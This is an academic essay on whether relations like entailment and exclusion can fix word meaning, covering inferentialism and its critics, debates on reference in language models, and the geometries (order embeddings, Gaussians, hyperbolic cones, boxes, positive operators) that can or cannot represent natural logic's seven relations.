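Distributional similarity and entailment also differ in how they can go wrong. Distributional similarity summarises how people use words. If many writers call spiders insects, the vectors for *spider* and *insect* may move closer together and still summarise the text accurately. But *spider* doesn't entail *insect*, however many people say so. Usage matters to entailment too, because the conventions of English determine which animals the two words apply to, but once those conventions are in place, most speakers can be wrong about what follows from what.

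Rotating all the vectors in a collection together may change every coordinate, but it preserves all lengths and angles. If Q is a rotation matrix, then (Qv) · (Qw) = v · w. So cosines describe how the vectors are arranged relative to one another, but not which way the whole arrangement points. Vectors resemble natural logic in this one respect, since its seven relations also leave something open.

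### What the seven relations leave open

MacCartney and Manning define the seven relations over sets of things. They treat even a name as a set with one member, so *USA* and *United States* are equivalent because they refer to the same country, while *JFK* and *FDR* exclude each other. The definitions therefore start from reference, the relation between a word and the things it applies to. This is awkward for the strong reading, according to which relations between words explain meaning.

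Defining equivalence by reference also treats some expressions with different meanings as equivalent. In the logician Gottlob Frege's example, "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, so they are equivalent under MacCartney and Manning's definition. Yet a person can understand both expressions and still deny that they name the same object.

A supporter of the strong reading can reverse the order of explanation. *A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism* (2026) describes inferentialism as starting from a sentence's good inferences and only then assigning it a formal value, if at all. Likewise, we could take "*turtle* entails *reptile*" as the basic fact and treat the sets as a convenient way to represent it. The join table would still work, because it takes relations as input and gives relations as output.

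However, relations without the sets no longer determine what the words apply to. We can see this in a universe of seven elements, the size that Bowman and colleagues used in their first experiment. Let the elements be 1 a sea turtle, 2 a pond turtle, 3 a snake, 4 a dog, 5 a cat, 6 a chair and 7 a table. Now swap 1 with 7, 2 with 6, and 3 with 5:

| Word | Original set | Set after the swap |
|---|---|---|
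| sea turtle | {1} | {7} |
| turtle | {1, 2} | {6, 7} |
| reptile | {1, 2, 3} | {5, 6, 7} |
| chair | {6} | {2} |

*Turtle* now applies to the chair and the table, and *chair* applies to the pond turtle. But *turtle* still entails *reptile* and excludes *chair*, and *sea turtle* still entails *turtle*.

The same is true of any rearrangement of the elements. Let π be a permutation, which sends each element to a different one or leaves it in place. Then:

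π(x ∩ y) = π(x) ∩ π(y) and π(x′) = π(x)′

The relation between two sets x and y depends only on which of four regions are empty: the overlap of x and y, the part of x outside y, the part of y outside x, and everything outside both. A permutation π of the domain maps each region to the corresponding region for π(x) and π(y), and a region is empty exactly when its image is. Permutations therefore preserve all seven relations.

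Seven elements have 7! = 5,040 permutations, including the one that changes nothing. If the vocabulary has enough words to tell all seven elements apart, each permutation gives a different assignment of sets to words, and the relations between words are the same in all 5,040.

If the vocabulary also has a word for every set that is neither empty nor universal, the only reassignments of meaning that preserve the relations are those that permute the individuals. One-member sets are the ones that contain no smaller set that has a word, so any such reassignment must send one-member sets to one-member sets. Where it sends a larger set then depends only on the one-member sets inside it. So even with the richest possible vocabulary, relations alone fix the meanings of words only up to a relabelling of the individuals. A smaller vocabulary can leave more open, such as how many reptiles there are.

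A valid argument stays valid after relabelling, so relabelling is no objection to the weak reading. It is a problem for the strong reading if meaning includes what a word applies to, because the relations don't determine whether *turtle* applies to turtles or to furniture.

Sometimes the relations are not enough to distinguish two words. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, considered the truths that philosophers traditionally count as true by meaning alone. "Cats are grown-up kittens" has the same form as "dogs are grown-up puppies", and "nothing is both a cat and a dog" means the same if the two words are swapped. If these were the only inferences that counted, *cat* and *dog* would have the same role.

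Block suggested two solutions. The first is to count every inference people make, including the one from *dog* to *barks*. This distinguishes the two words, but it doesn't rule out relabelling the animals, because a permutation also changes which things *barks* applies to. The second is to extend inferential roles outside the head to the things people talk about.

### Meaning as inferential role

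The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave inferentialism its modern form in the 1950s, and Robert Brandom developed it in detail from the 1990s. On their view, as *Elenchus* (2026) summarises it, a sentence's meaning consists of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. These three relations correspond closely to reverse entailment, forward entailment and the two exclusion relations of natural logic.

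Inferentialism and natural logic also treat ordinary inferences alike. In both, "this is a fruit" follows from "this is an apple" without the extra premise "all apples are fruit", which a logician may say the argument needs. Sellars held that the inference is good because of what the words mean, and called such inferences material, as opposed to formal. In natural logic, the step is made by substituting *fruit* for *apple*. Sellars's account of what makes the step good differs from that of MacCartney and Manning, who appeal to the set of apples and the set of fruit.

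Brandom treats inference as something people do together. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he names semantic inferentialism and normative pragmatism as two pillars of his philosophy. On his account, a speaker who makes an assertion takes on a commitment, and other people keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Someone who says that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton is committed to Princeton being east of Pittsburgh. The rules of inference are norms about what speakers ought to infer, which may differ from what they usually infer.

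Brandom ties meaning to perceptual experience as well as to relations between words. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explain that he rejects "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves out perceptual experience, and includes the circumstances in which it is right to apply a word, such as when a speaker sees something red. This rules out many relabellings, because a person looking at a chair isn't entitled to say "that's a turtle". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also concludes that even inferentialism needs some interaction with the world.

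Block preferred a two-factor theory, in which meaning depends on both the role an expression plays inside a person's head and what the expression refers to. So neither he nor Brandom holds the view that the permutation argument refutes, which is that meaning consists only of relations between words.

### Fodor and Lepore's objections

The best-known critics of inferential role semantics are Fodor and Lepore. Their paper *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* begins with the old objection that the theory leads to holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends on all of its inferential connections. If some inferences make up a word's meaning, and no principle separates them from the rest, it is hard to avoid counting them all. But no two people make exactly the same inferences, so no two people would mean the same thing by their words.

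Block illustrates the problem with an example about rattling snakes. Suppose Ann infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" and Ben does not. If every inference counts toward meaning, they mean different things by *rattling*, *snake* and *dangerous*, so they aren't disagreeing when Ann says that rattling snakes are dangerous and Ben denies it.

In his reply, one factor, the role inside the head, can differ from person to person, while the other, reference, determines whether people agree. Someone who once said "toads cause warts" and now denies it has changed her mind about a single claim, because the words still refer to toads and warts. This solves the problem, but only by using reference to explain agreement, which inference was supposed to explain on the strong reading.

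Brandom replies that a metallurgist understands *tellurium* better than he does, but both use a concept whose norms determine which inferences are correct. Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, answered that people can also disagree about norms. If one person thinks it permissible to infer *animal* from *dog* and another doesn't, we need to know whether that difference in norms is a difference in meaning. Brandom would have to say which norms belong to a concept, and Fodor and Lepore found no answer in his work.

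Their newer objection concerned compositionality, the principle that what a phrase or sentence means depends only on what its words mean and how they are put together. This principle explains how people understand sentences they have never seen or heard. Many inferences fit it, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown animal", which holds because *cow* entails *animal*. But a person who believes that brown cows are dangerous will also infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", and that inference comes from neither *brown* nor *cow*.

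Replacing inferences with probabilities doesn't help. The probability of being dangerous could be low for brown things and low for cows but high for brown cows, if there are few brown cows and nearly all of them are dangerous.

An inferentialist could say that only analytic inferences, those valid because of meaning alone, count toward meaning. The inference from "brown cow" to "brown animal" would count, but the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous" would not. This account is circular, because it defines analytic inference in terms of the meaning it is supposed to explain. Many philosophers also accept W. V. Quine's argument that there is no principled line between analytic truths and all others, called synthetic. Fodor and Lepore concluded that anyone who accepts both inferential role semantics and compositionality must also accept the analytic–synthetic distinction.

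Block's answer was to put more into the meanings of single words. If the role of "cow" includes "dangerous if brown", then the role of "brown cow" does follow from the roles of its parts. He called this hyper-compositionality. It technically satisfies compositionality, but he conceded that it doesn't explain how people represent and combine word meanings. That needs a separate psychological theory, even though explaining how people understand new sentences was a main reason for accepting compositionality.

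Other inferentialists relax the principle of compositionality. Arai and Tsugawa report that Brandom warned against treating languages as more compositional than they are. Jaroslav Peregrin regards compositionality as a way to divide the meaning of a whole among its parts, not as a description of how anyone builds the whole.

Natural logic avoids the brown cow problem by keeping its list of word relations short. It needs an entry for *cow* and *animal*, and the rules of projection derive the relations between longer expressions. But the list can include facts about the world, such as that *skiing* excludes *sleeping*, as well as analytic truths. An entry only has to be true on the weak reading, while the strong reading requires an explanation of whether a fact about skiers is part of the meaning of *skiing*.

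Brandom faces the same difficulty when he counts inferring "thunder will be heard soon" from "lightning is seen now" as part of grasping the concepts of lightning and thunder. Fodor and Lepore object that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, regardless of the rules of any language.

### Can relations learned from text be enough?

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because it has no access to what words refer to. They imagined an octopus that listens in on a conversation between two people on land and learns to predict their words well. Its skill with the word *coconut* and its knowledge of how that word relates to others wouldn't help it pick out a coconut, because it has never encountered what any of these words refer to.

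As in the permutation argument, the octopus may have all the relations right and still not know which things the words apply to.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) give the main defence in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand *justice*, which has no clear referent, and *perpetual motion machine*, which can have none. Even the meaning of a concrete term like *postage stamp* doesn't seem to depend on a fixed set of things. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or sell stamps that exist only online, and we would still recognise them as stamps because people would buy them to get letters delivered. On this view, the meaning of *stamp* comes from its relations to concepts such as *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*.

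Text contains evidence about these relations because people who have the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, and in which language models matched their own structure to the structure of the world after a few examples linking words to the world. They also note that word vectors from two languages can be aligned well enough for translation without a dictionary.

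*Red*, *orange* and *blue* exclude one another, so natural logic assigns each pair the same one of its seven relations, and swapping *orange* with *blue* leaves those relations unchanged. But orange looks more like red than blue does. If a model's vectors have the same pattern of similarities, most ways of matching its colour words to colours will fit that pattern badly. The graded relations in vectors can therefore carry information about reference that natural logic leaves out.

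Someone still has to supply the colours, because matching two structures requires access to both, and the octopus has access to only one. The translation result has the same limit because it links words only to other words. In the universe of seven elements, all 5,040 possibilities remain if there are no links to the world. Pointing out the sea turtle reduces them to 720, and pointing out three elements leaves 24, so a few links can rule out most of the possibilities.

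Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role, which matters for some words and not for others. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what a coconut looks like. They compare the octopus to people who used the word *water* before anyone knew water's chemical composition. Those people had a less complete concept than a chemist, but the word still meant something to them. This is a good reply to the claim that text gives a system no meaning at all, but it doesn't show that text alone enables a system to refer.

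Language models may also inherit reference from the people who wrote their training data. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reviews philosophers who argue for this view. Someone who has never met the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and knows nothing true about him, can still use the name *Peano* to refer to him because they got the name from a community that uses it for him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model could refer in the same way. If they are right, a word's history determines its reference, and the permutation argument loses its force against language models. But reference would then not come from the relations the model has learned.

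### Do language models support inferentialism?

Arai and Tsugawa argue that inferentialism suits language models better than theories based on truth or distribution do. Language models learn inferences such as the one from *apple* to *fruit* without anyone programming in rules of logic, much as Sellars described. They learn "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" by the same process, and no label marks the first as analytic. Arai and Tsugawa think this weakens Fodor and Lepore's objection to inferentialism, which relies on the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. But a single learning process can produce different kinds of knowledge, so the way models learn doesn't show that they treat the two sentences alike.

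They also imagine replacing every "apples are red" in the training text with "apples are rainbow-colored". The model would probably then output the false claim, which they take as evidence that it doesn't represent the world. This is weak evidence, because a person who learned about apples only from falsified books would make the same mistake.

One proposal places Brandom's norms in the part of training where people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. On this view, negative feedback works like a social sanction. But people can prefer a false answer, and Brandom distinguishes what people do from what is correct. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives models a smaller role in Brandom's account. They produce candidate moves in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and humans decide whether those moves are correct. Taking part fully would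 require speakers who hold one another accountable. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* also turns from reference to commitment and accountability, because a model may refer successfully and still say something false.

Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that inferentialism deals with separate propositions, which a speaker either is or isn't committed to, while a language model computes with continuous vectors. This mismatch also affects the 2014 proposal. Finding discrete logical relations in such vectors takes further work, whichever theory of meaning is right.

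Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the inferentialist account of language models altogether. They consider the word *and*, which should suit the account best. Its role consists of two rules, one that lets us infer "A and B" from A and B, and one that lets us infer either one from "A and B". An electronic AND gate has the same structure, since its output voltage is high exactly when both inputs are high, but its output doesn't mean anything. They conclude that a model that follows the rules expresses *and* only if A and B already express propositions.

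They also imagine a language called English*, which has the same grammar as English but a very different interpretation. If people produced the same text in English*, a model trained on it would have the same weights as one trained on the English text. This is the permutation argument applied to a whole body of text, and it shows that the text doesn't determine reference by itself. It doesn't rule out inherited reference, because the two bodies of text would have different histories. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that inheriting a word's reference requires an intention to use it as others do, which they think models lack. Some philosophers in Millière and Buckner's review deny that this intention is necessary.

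In one supporting argument, they wrongly say that a model encodes *bat* in the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the token's starting vector, not of the contextual vectors in a transformer's later layers.

Millière and Buckner are cautious about the inferentialist account. Block's version of conceptual role connects perception to action, and language models neither perceive nor act in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether the statistical relations that models learn are real inferential roles or only imitations that lack the norms. Researchers disagree about the broader question too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's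 view that the question is empirical and that we should study models' representations to see whether they have the right structure. Such studies can test whether a model's vectors support correct inferences, which is all the weak reading requires, but not whether following a norm takes more than making correct inferences.

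## Why is similarity not entailment, and which vector geometries can represent it?

Whether vectors support correct inferences depends partly on how we compare them, and the usual comparison, cosine similarity, is a poor guide to entailment. Suppose we count how often three words occur near four others. These numbers are invented:

| | swim | eggs | river | species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turtle | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
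| crocodile | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| reptile | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The cosine of *turtle* and *reptile* is 20 / (√34 × √36), or about 0.57, in either order, so it can't show which word entails the other.

*Turtle* and *crocodile* are a bigger problem. Nothing is both a turtle and a crocodile, yet the two words have a similarity score of 0.96, much higher than the score for *turtle* and *reptile*. If the cutoff for entailment is low enough to include *turtle* and *reptile*, it also includes *turtle* and *crocodile*.

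The same thing happens with real text. People write similar sentences about turtles and crocodiles because both swim and lay eggs, but they tend to reserve *reptile* for classifying animals. Linguists call *turtle* and *crocodile* co-hyponyms because they share a hypernym, *reptile*. Antonyms also appear in similar contexts. For example, water, weather and coffee can all be *hot* or *cold*. Distributional similarity mostly measures whether one word could replace another in a text, and replacing a word with its opposite usually gives a sentence someone might write.

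### Do general words occur wherever specific words do?

One way to get a direction out of context counts is to look for inclusion. If we can call every turtle a reptile, then *reptile* ought to turn up wherever *turtle* does. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) states this as the distributional inclusion hypothesis: we should expect the prominent contexts of a hyponym to be among those of its hypernym. Weeds precision is a simple measure based on it:

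WeedsPrec(x → y) = (sum of x[c] over the contexts c that x and y share) / (sum of x[c] over all contexts c of x)

Here x[c] is the weight of context c in the vector for x. The measure is 1 if y occurs in every context where x occurs.

In the invented table, *turtle* → *reptile* scores (4 + 3) / 10 = 0.7 and *reptile* → *turtle* scores (2 + 4) / 10 = 0.6, so the correct direction scores higher. But *turtle* → *crocodile* scores 1, the maximum, because crocodiles also swim, lay eggs and live in rivers. No turtle is a crocodile, so inclusion doesn't separate entailment from exclusion.

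The hypothesis itself is also doubtful. In *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?*, Emerson (2020) repeats Laura Rimell's example that *mane* is a likely context for *lion* but not for *animal*. People choose words as specific as the conversation needs, so hardly anyone writes "the animal shook its mane" when they could write "the lion".

Polarity is also a problem. *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis for Tensor-based Composition* (2016) points out that the hypothesis only makes sense in upward monotone contexts. "She has never owned a turtle" doesn't entail "She has never owned a reptile", but a context count records *owned* the same way with or without *never*.

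Word frequency can also be mistaken for generality. A related measure, ClarkeDE, adds up the smaller of the two weights for each context and divides the sum by the total weight of x. The sum is the same in both directions, so only the totals can make the two scores differ. With raw counts, the rarer word therefore always seems to entail the more common one. *Distributional Inclusion Vector Embedding for Unsupervised Hypernymy Detection* (2017) introduced an asymmetric distance to measure inclusion without interference from word frequency.

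Most measures of this kind also need large, sparse vectors with no negative numbers, which rules out learned embeddings.

### Classifiers that learn typical hypernyms

Another approach is to train a classifier on the vectors for many labeled word pairs, so that it learns to predict whether one word entails the other. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (2015), Omer Levy and colleagues concluded that such classifiers mostly do not learn the relation between the two words.

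They found that the classifiers often learned which words are typical hypernyms. *Animal* is the hypernym in many training pairs, so a classifier can do well by accepting almost any pair that ends in *animal*. When the team mismatched the words of true pairs to create pairs like *turtle* and *furniture*, the classifiers accepted them nearly as often as the true pairs.

For a linear classifier, we can see why. It scores a pair by taking a weighted sum of the coordinates of x and adding a weighted sum of the coordinates of y, so s(x, y) = a · x + b · y. Then:

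s(turtle, reptile) + s(chair, furniture) = s(turtle, furniture) + s(chair, reptile)

If both true pairs score above the cutoff, at least one of the mismatched pairs must also score above it. To avoid this, the classifier needs a term in which the two vectors interact, such as the products of their coordinates in one of the 2014 networks.

In *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015), Beltagy, Cheng and colleagues extracted 10,213 pairs of words and phrases that their system needed for SICK, a test of inference between sentences. They reported that distributional information helped on these pairs. Only 177 of the pairs were contradictions, so the result is only weak evidence about exclusion.

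Two members of that team, Stephen Roller and Katrin Erk, later traced part of the typical-hypernym signal to phrases like "reptiles such as turtles". Linguists call these Hearst patterns, after Marti Hearst, who proposed using them to find hypernyms. A word that often comes just before "such as" is probably a hypernym of something. *Hearst Patterns Revisited* (2018) compared inclusion measures with counts of these patterns, and the counts did better. This makes sense because "reptiles such as turtles" is evidence that *reptile* is a hypernym of *turtle* in particular, and not of an unrelated word like *chair*.

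### Order embeddings

Several models build direction into the space itself. They give each word a region, or something like one, and treat entailment as containment.

Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, used vectors with no negative coordinates. In their model, x entails y if every coordinate of x is at least as large as the matching coordinate of y. The most general concept is at the origin. If *reptile* is (1, 1) and *turtle* is (2, 1), then *turtle* entails *reptile* but not the reverse. The penalty for breaking the rule is:

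E(x, y) = ‖max(0, y − x)‖²

The penalty E(x, y) is 0 when x is *turtle* and y is *reptile*, and 1 when we swap them. Training minimises the sum of E(x, y) over true pairs and max(0, α − E(x, y)) over false ones, which pushes the penalty towards 0 for true pairs and towards at least the margin α for false ones.

The team tested this on WordNet, which has about 838,000 links from a concept to a more general one, counting both direct and indirect links. They withheld 4,000 of these links for testing and made false pairs by replacing one concept in a true pair with a random one. Order embeddings classified 90.6% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 84.2% for the same model with cosine distance.

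However, a program that only chained together the links in the training data got 88.2%, so the gain over simple transitivity is small. The model also learns a separate vector for each concept, so it cannot place a concept that it never saw in training.

The geometry can't represent exclusion. We can think of each word as the set of all points whose coordinates are at least as large as its own. Any two of these sets overlap. If *chair* is (0, 3), for instance, the point (2, 3) falls under both *turtle* and *chair*. Two sets also can't cover the whole space unless one of the words is at the origin, because otherwise neither set includes the origin. The geometry can therefore represent only equivalence, entailment in either direction, and independence. When Vendrov and colleagues applied the method to SNLI, they had to merge contradiction with neutral. On the resulting two labels, they got 88.6%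 accuracy, against 79.3% with cosine distance.

With only two coordinates, this ordering is the same as the order of cause and effect in a spacetime with one dimension of space. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025) used a spacetime with two dimensions of space and embedded 82,115 WordNet nouns in it without error. A taxonomy evidently needs very few dimensions, but the embedding stored known links, which is easier than predicting missing ones. Any two future light cones in such a spacetime also eventually overlap.

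### Gaussian embeddings

Luke Vilnis and Andrew McCallum proposed representing a word as a Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud of probability with a centre and a spread. General words get wide clouds and specific words get narrow ones. To compare the clouds for x and y, we can use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly y's distribution describes points drawn from x's. In one dimension, with means μ and standard deviations σ, it is:

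KL(x ‖ y) = ln(σ_y / σ_x) + (σ_x² + (μ_x − μ_y)²) / (2σ_y²) − ½

Suppose both clouds are centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for *turtle* and 2 for *reptile*. The divergence is 0.32 from *turtle* to *reptile* and 0.81 from *reptile* to *turtle*. We count a pair as an entailment if its divergence is below a threshold. Training lowers the divergence for true pairs and raises it for false ones. Vendrov and colleagues got 86.6% with this method on their WordNet test, which is below the transitivity baseline. *Hierarchical Density Order Embeddings* (2018) refined the method by ignoring divergences below a threshold, and reached 92.3%.

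A Gaussian has some density everywhere, so it isn't strictly a region, and no two Gaussians are fully disjoint. Emerson adds that a general word spreads its probability more thinly than a specific one. A point in the middle of the *dog* Gaussian may therefore have a lower density under *animal* than under *dog*, even though both words apply to it.

Divergences don't guarantee a consistent order either. *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures* (Vilnis, Li and colleagues, 2018) constructs five Gaussians for which the natural rule, keeping whichever direction scores higher, produces a cycle. Each word in such a cycle would entail the next, and the last would entail the first.

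A large divergence in both directions means that neither word entails the other. It doesn't tell us whether they exclude each other.

### Hyperbolic entailment cones

Taxonomies branch, so they have far more words near the bottom than near the top. The words at the bottom get crowded together in Euclidean space, but the volume of hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from any point, which leaves room for all the branches.

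In 2018, Octavian Ganea, Gary Bécigneul and Thomas Hofmann combined hyperbolic space with containment. They placed words inside a ball of radius 1, with general words nearer the centre, and gave each word x a cone that opens outwards. The half-angle of the cone is:

ψ(x) = arcsin(K(1 − ‖x‖²) / ‖x‖)

K is a constant, and the cone gets narrower as x approaches the edge of the ball. The word y entails x if y lies inside x's cone, meaning that the angle at x between the cone's axis and the shortest path to y is at most ψ(x). The penalty is the amount by which the angle exceeds ψ(x), and the training objective has the same form as for order embeddings. On WordNet nouns, the cones predicted withheld links better than order embeddings did, provided the training data included some of the indirect links.

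Cones can be nested, partly overlapping or disjoint, so this geometry can represent exclusion as well as entailment. Training doesn't enforce exclusion, however, because for a false pair the objective only requires y to lie outside x's cone, and the two cones may still overlap. The geometry can't represent negation or cover, because both require two cones that together fill the ball, and no cone contains the ball's centre.

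Emerson uses the word *bass* to criticise earlier hyperbolic embeddings that relied on distance. WordNet lists *bass* under *singer*, *voice*, *melody*, *pitch* and *instrument*, and keeping it close to all of these also pulls them towards one another. Cones reduce the problem because the cones for *singer* and *instrument* only have to overlap somewhere.

### Box embeddings

Vilnis and colleagues represented each word as a box, with a range of values for every coordinate, after noticing a flaw in a probabilistic version of order embeddings. In that version, the probability of a word is the volume of its region, and the regions always overlap so much that learning one fact can never make another less likely. For example, learning that something is a plant can't lower the probability that it is a dog.

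Boxes don't have this problem. Take a square with sides of length 1 as the universe, and put four words in it:

| Word | Horizontal range | Vertical range | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| reptile | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 |
| turtle | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.06 |
| pet | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.12 |
| chair | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.04 |

The *turtle* box lies inside the *reptile* box, so *turtle* entails *reptile*. *Turtle* and *chair* exclude each other because their boxes don't overlap, and the relation is alternation because most of the square is outside both. *Turtle* and *pet* overlap in an area of 0.02, but neither contains the other, so they are independent. The areas also give probabilities. A turtle is certain to be a reptile, a reptile has a 0.06 / 0.20 = 30% chance of being a turtle, and a turtle has a one in three chance of being a pet.

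*Nonturtle* should be the whole square with a hole where *turtle* is, which isn't a box. The smallest box containing it is the entire square, which would make turtles nonturtles. The largest box that avoids *turtle* is the strip to its right, from 0.4 to 1, with an area of 0.6 instead of 0.94. With this strip, *turtle* and *nonturtle* still exclude each other but no longer exhaust the square, so their relation is alternation instead of negation. *Reptile* and *nonturtle* should be related by cover, since everything is either a reptile or not a turtle. But the point (0.05, 0.05) is in neither box, so their relation is independence instead.

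There are exceptions. The left and right halves of the square are complements, and two wide strips can overlap and together cover it. But this only works for boxes that span the full range of every coordinate except one, and very few words could have boxes like that.

Vilnis and colleagues acknowledge that the complement of a box isn't a box. They argue that a knowledge base often doesn't need true complements, and that even *mortal* and *immortal* aren't complements, because *color* is neither. That may be fair for a taxonomy, but it's less convincing for sentences, where *not* creates complements all the time.

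They also show that we can calculate probabilities for negated words by adding and subtracting volumes, without giving those words boxes. We can determine relations involving negated words in a similar way. *Reptile* and *nonturtle* are related by cover exactly when *turtle* lies strictly inside *reptile*, which we can check with two boxes. But this method relies on an explicit rule about *non-*, and the vectors only represent the containment.

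Training adjusts the boxes to fit known conditional probabilities as closely as possible. When two boxes should overlap but don't, small movements leave their shared volume at zero, so the team used a substitute objective that draws them together. On the WordNet test, boxes scored 92.2%, or 92.3% with extra probabilities estimated from the hierarchy, against 91.6% for the probabilistic order embeddings. The false pairs in this test are random substitutions, so a high score doesn't show that the boxes capture exclusion. The team also stopped false pairs from shrinking boxes during training, because the shrinking was creating disjoint pairs artificially.

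### Positive operators

A fifth approach comes from a framework in which grammar determines how word vectors combine into a sentence representation. It represents each word as a positive operator, a tool borrowed from quantum mechanics. A positive operator is a symmetric matrix A for which vᵀAv ≥ 0 for every vector v. A word with matrix A entails a word with matrix B if B − A is also positive.

For example, let *turtle* and *reptile* be 2 × 2 diagonal matrices with diagonals (1, 0) and (1, 1). *Reptile* minus *turtle* has diagonal (0, 1) and is positive, while *turtle* minus *reptile* has diagonal (0, −1) and is not. Dea Bankova and colleagues introduced a graded version, in which the strength with which A entails B is the largest k for which B − kA is positive.

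Martha Lewis built such operators in 2019 without any training objective. She took a word's hyponyms from WordNet, multiplied each hyponym's vector by its own transpose to get a matrix, and added up the matrices. Before any rescaling, *reptile* minus *turtle* is the sum for the reptiles that aren't turtles, so it has to be positive. She reported competitive results on tests of hyponymy between words and entailment between short sentences. The word-level entailments come from WordNet, though, so the sentence results are more informative.

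In principle, this is the most expressive of the five geometries. Consider only the operators that project onto a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Each subspace P has an orthogonal complement P′, which contains every vector at right angles to all of P. We can then define the relations as follows:

- forward entailment: P lies strictly inside Q
- alternation: P lies strictly inside Q′
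- cover: P′ lies strictly inside Q
- negation: P equals Q′

Equivalence, reverse entailment and independence follow directly. The definite entries in the join table still hold because they require only that containment is transitive and that taking complements reverses it.

In natural logic, *turtle* and *nonturtle* exhaust the universe because everything is one or the other. A line and its orthogonal complement together span the whole vector space, but they don't exhaust it in this sense, because most vectors, such as one halfway between *turtle* and *nonturtle*, lie in neither.

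Exclusion also fails in practice if we start from distributional vectors. It requires the vectors for *turtle* and *crocodile* to be at right angles, but they point in nearly the same direction because the words occur in the same contexts. The standard ways of combining operators preserve their order. This works for *some*, but *no* reverses the order, which requires a separate operation such as subtracting the operator from the identity matrix.

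The table sums up what each geometry can express, whatever its training actually teaches it.

| Geometry | Equivalence | Forward and reverse entailment | Alternation | Negation | Cover | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | roughly | no | no | no | no | no |
| Order embeddings | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Gaussian embeddings | yes | with a threshold | no | no | no | not distinct from exclusion |
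| Hyperbolic cones | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Boxes | yes | yes | yes | rarely | rarely | yes |
| Projections | yes | yes | if orthogonal | in a weaker sense | in a weaker sense | yes |

### Hierarchy in the vectors of language models

Nobody designs a language model's vectors to represent a taxonomy, but hierarchies show up in them anyway. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma, an open model from Google. They used its unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors with which a model scores each possible next token. Their theory predicts that the vector for a general concept is at right angles to whatever a more specific concept adds to it:

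animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

Expanding the equation gives animal · mammal = |animal|², and by Pythagoras the vector for *mammal* must be longer than the one for *animal*. For example, if *animal* is (2, 0) and *mammal* is (2, 1), their dot product is 4, which equals the squared length of *animal* but is less than the squared length of *mammal*, which is 5. So although the dot product is symmetric, we can use it with the two lengths to tell which concept is more general. Cosine similarity divides out the lengths, so it can't tell us which concept is more general.

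The evidence for this geometry was weak at first, because orthogonality alone proves little. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, applied the same method to emotions and to sets of unrelated words such as *toaster*, *penguin* and *jelly*, and the vectors were orthogonal there too.

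One of the paper's authors replied in the comments with new controls. Choosing a random parent for each concept destroyed the pattern, but shuffling the words did not, as long as each parent's set of words still contained its child's. This suggests that the overlap was producing the effect. However, when the team estimated parent and child from separate words, only the unshuffled version stayed orthogonal, which is fairly good evidence that the pattern reflects meaning.

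The post's complaint about emotions is harder to answer. The vectors for *joy* and *sadness* are roughly orthogonal, though we might expect them to point in opposite directions. The researchers argued that some contexts make both words more likely, so there is no reason to expect opposite vectors. They may be right about prediction, but this geometry doesn't represent joy and sadness as mutually exclusive.

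Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, attribute the hierarchy in word vectors to how often words occur together. The closer two words are in WordNet's tree, the more often they co-occur, after allowing for how common each word is. Assuming this, they proved that the main directions of variation in word2vec vectors split the tree from coarse to fine. In their example, one direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B, and vectors built only from their co-occurrence formula reproduced the approximate orthogonality that Park and colleagues had reported.

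The formula depends only on the distance between two words in the tree. Because distance is symmetric, the formula describes the tree's shape but doesn't indicate which of two linked words is more general. The leading direction may retain some of that information, since it varies only with a word's depth in the tree, but the paper doesn't test whether depth is enough to predict entailment.

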